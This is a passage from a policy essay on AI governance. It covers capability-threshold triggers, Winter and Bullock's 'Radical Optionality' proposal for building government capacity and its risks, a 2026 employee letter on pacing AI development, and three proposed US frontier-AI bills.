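Anthropic's policy allows some action before performance is known, because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress. A company that waited for proof of a doubling would respond only after the doubling had happened. But an expectation is the company's own forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a test score. A company could delay its forecast to avoid restrictions, or bring it forward if investors like to hear about rapid progress. Nothing in these documents shows that Anthropic did either, but a regulator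 shouldn't rely on a forecast that only the regulated company can make.

A government can make triggers more reliable by requiring the response by a fixed date once a model is near the threshold, unless the developer shows that the model is still clearly below it. This would give the developer a reason to pay for good measurements and disclose them. The government could also use several triggers, including some that outsiders can see, such as a serious incident or a public model passing a given test. A trigger based on public models may come late, however, because a company may have been using a stronger model internally for months.

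### Building the institution first

A trigger is of little use if nobody is ready to respond. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers that they might need later. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI, where Bullock is a senior research fellow. Their argument has four assumptions:

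- AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to govern it.
- A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity to govern it will take years, so governments can't wait until it exists.

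The last assumption makes the case urgent. In the earlier example, the law on open models arrived 11 months late without preparation and a month early with it.

Most of the proposed measures would collect information or add skilled staff. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones to a government agency, and auditors would check the companies' statements. The law would protect employees who report dangers. Governments would hire more specialists, test models, help companies protect their models from theft, and share findings with allies.

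Winter and Bullock think these measures would place very little burden on companies. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. No AI company that commented on the proposal objected to the basic idea. But the rule depended on a contested use of emergency law, and the government abandoned it after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

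They also want legislators to let agencies define which models a rule covers, because an agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, so the comparison exaggerates the fall in cost, but the $100 million threshold would still have needed changing almost at once.

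### How much to spend, and what could go wrong

The proposal is "radical" because of its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to commit an "extraordinary" amount of money and political effort to it, according to a passage Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 456*. They reason that if AI may matter as much as the industrial revolution, almost any realistic measure that improves the outcome is worth its price to taxpayers.

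High stakes justify a large budget, but a government still has to work out which measures are useful. However important AI becomes, a reporting system is useless if no official reads the reports, and so is a test that can't change a decision. Hiring may also be a tighter limit than money. Bullock (2026) points out that Britain gives its AI Security Institute ten times as much funding as the US equivalent, which suggests that the United States could do a lot more. But private companies can pay specialists many times a government salary, and two agencies that compete for the same few people may only raise each other's costs. Winter and Bullock recognise the hiring problem and suggest, among other things, a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They also accept that most of their measures would be unnecessary if AI stopped improving.

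Another objection is mission creep. An agency with the staff and powers to regulate may look for reasons to use them, and Bullock adds that a government may start to imagine problems because it has the tools to address them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting rules and hiring reforms do not lend themselves to abuse, and that elected officials should supervise the agencies. Clark, who works at Anthropic and supports all their recommendations, is less confident, and warns that a sufficiently motivated government can turn a power into something far more forceful than its drafters imagined.

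For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock don't propose expanding emergency powers such as the Defense Production Act. They point to a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appears to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a company for its position in a contract negotiation. This is a problem for Dean Ball's case for waiting, which relied on such emergency powers. A government might misuse them, and one with better information and more staff would need them less.

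Agencies can also act faster by skipping public comment on a draft rule, but people then lose a chance to object. In Cambridge, the public hearings led to stricter oversight than the scientists had proposed. A government could hold public discussions while it is still collecting information, and agree in advance on the few situations in which an agency may skip public comment.

Political control of agencies may be a bigger threat to their capacity than excessive zeal. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the US Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence a week earlier, and argued that this makes it very hard to build expert staff. Bullock and Winter's plan depends on staff staying long enough to become good at the work.

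### The 2026 letter and bills

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to prepare in a similar way by supporting an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Without such tools, a government that later decided to slow development might have no practical way to do so.

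Members of Congress have gone further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer in December 2026, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
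| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

These proposals combine capacity with the power to use it, which goes beyond what Winter and Bullock recommend for now. The combination makes mission creep a more serious concern, especially if the bills set no standard of evidence for blocking a model. But an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can do little if nobody has the authority to stop its release.

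The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem outsiders faced with Anthropic's threshold, because government evaluators inside a company could see unreleased models without needing its permission. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models kept improving at twice their earlier rate, they would make three years of progress at the old pace before the evaluators began. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for staff now. Winter and Bullock's first step for the United States is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests AI models for the government, a basis in law, a wider remit and more money. The center could then start hiring and training evaluators while legislators debate the evaluators' powers.
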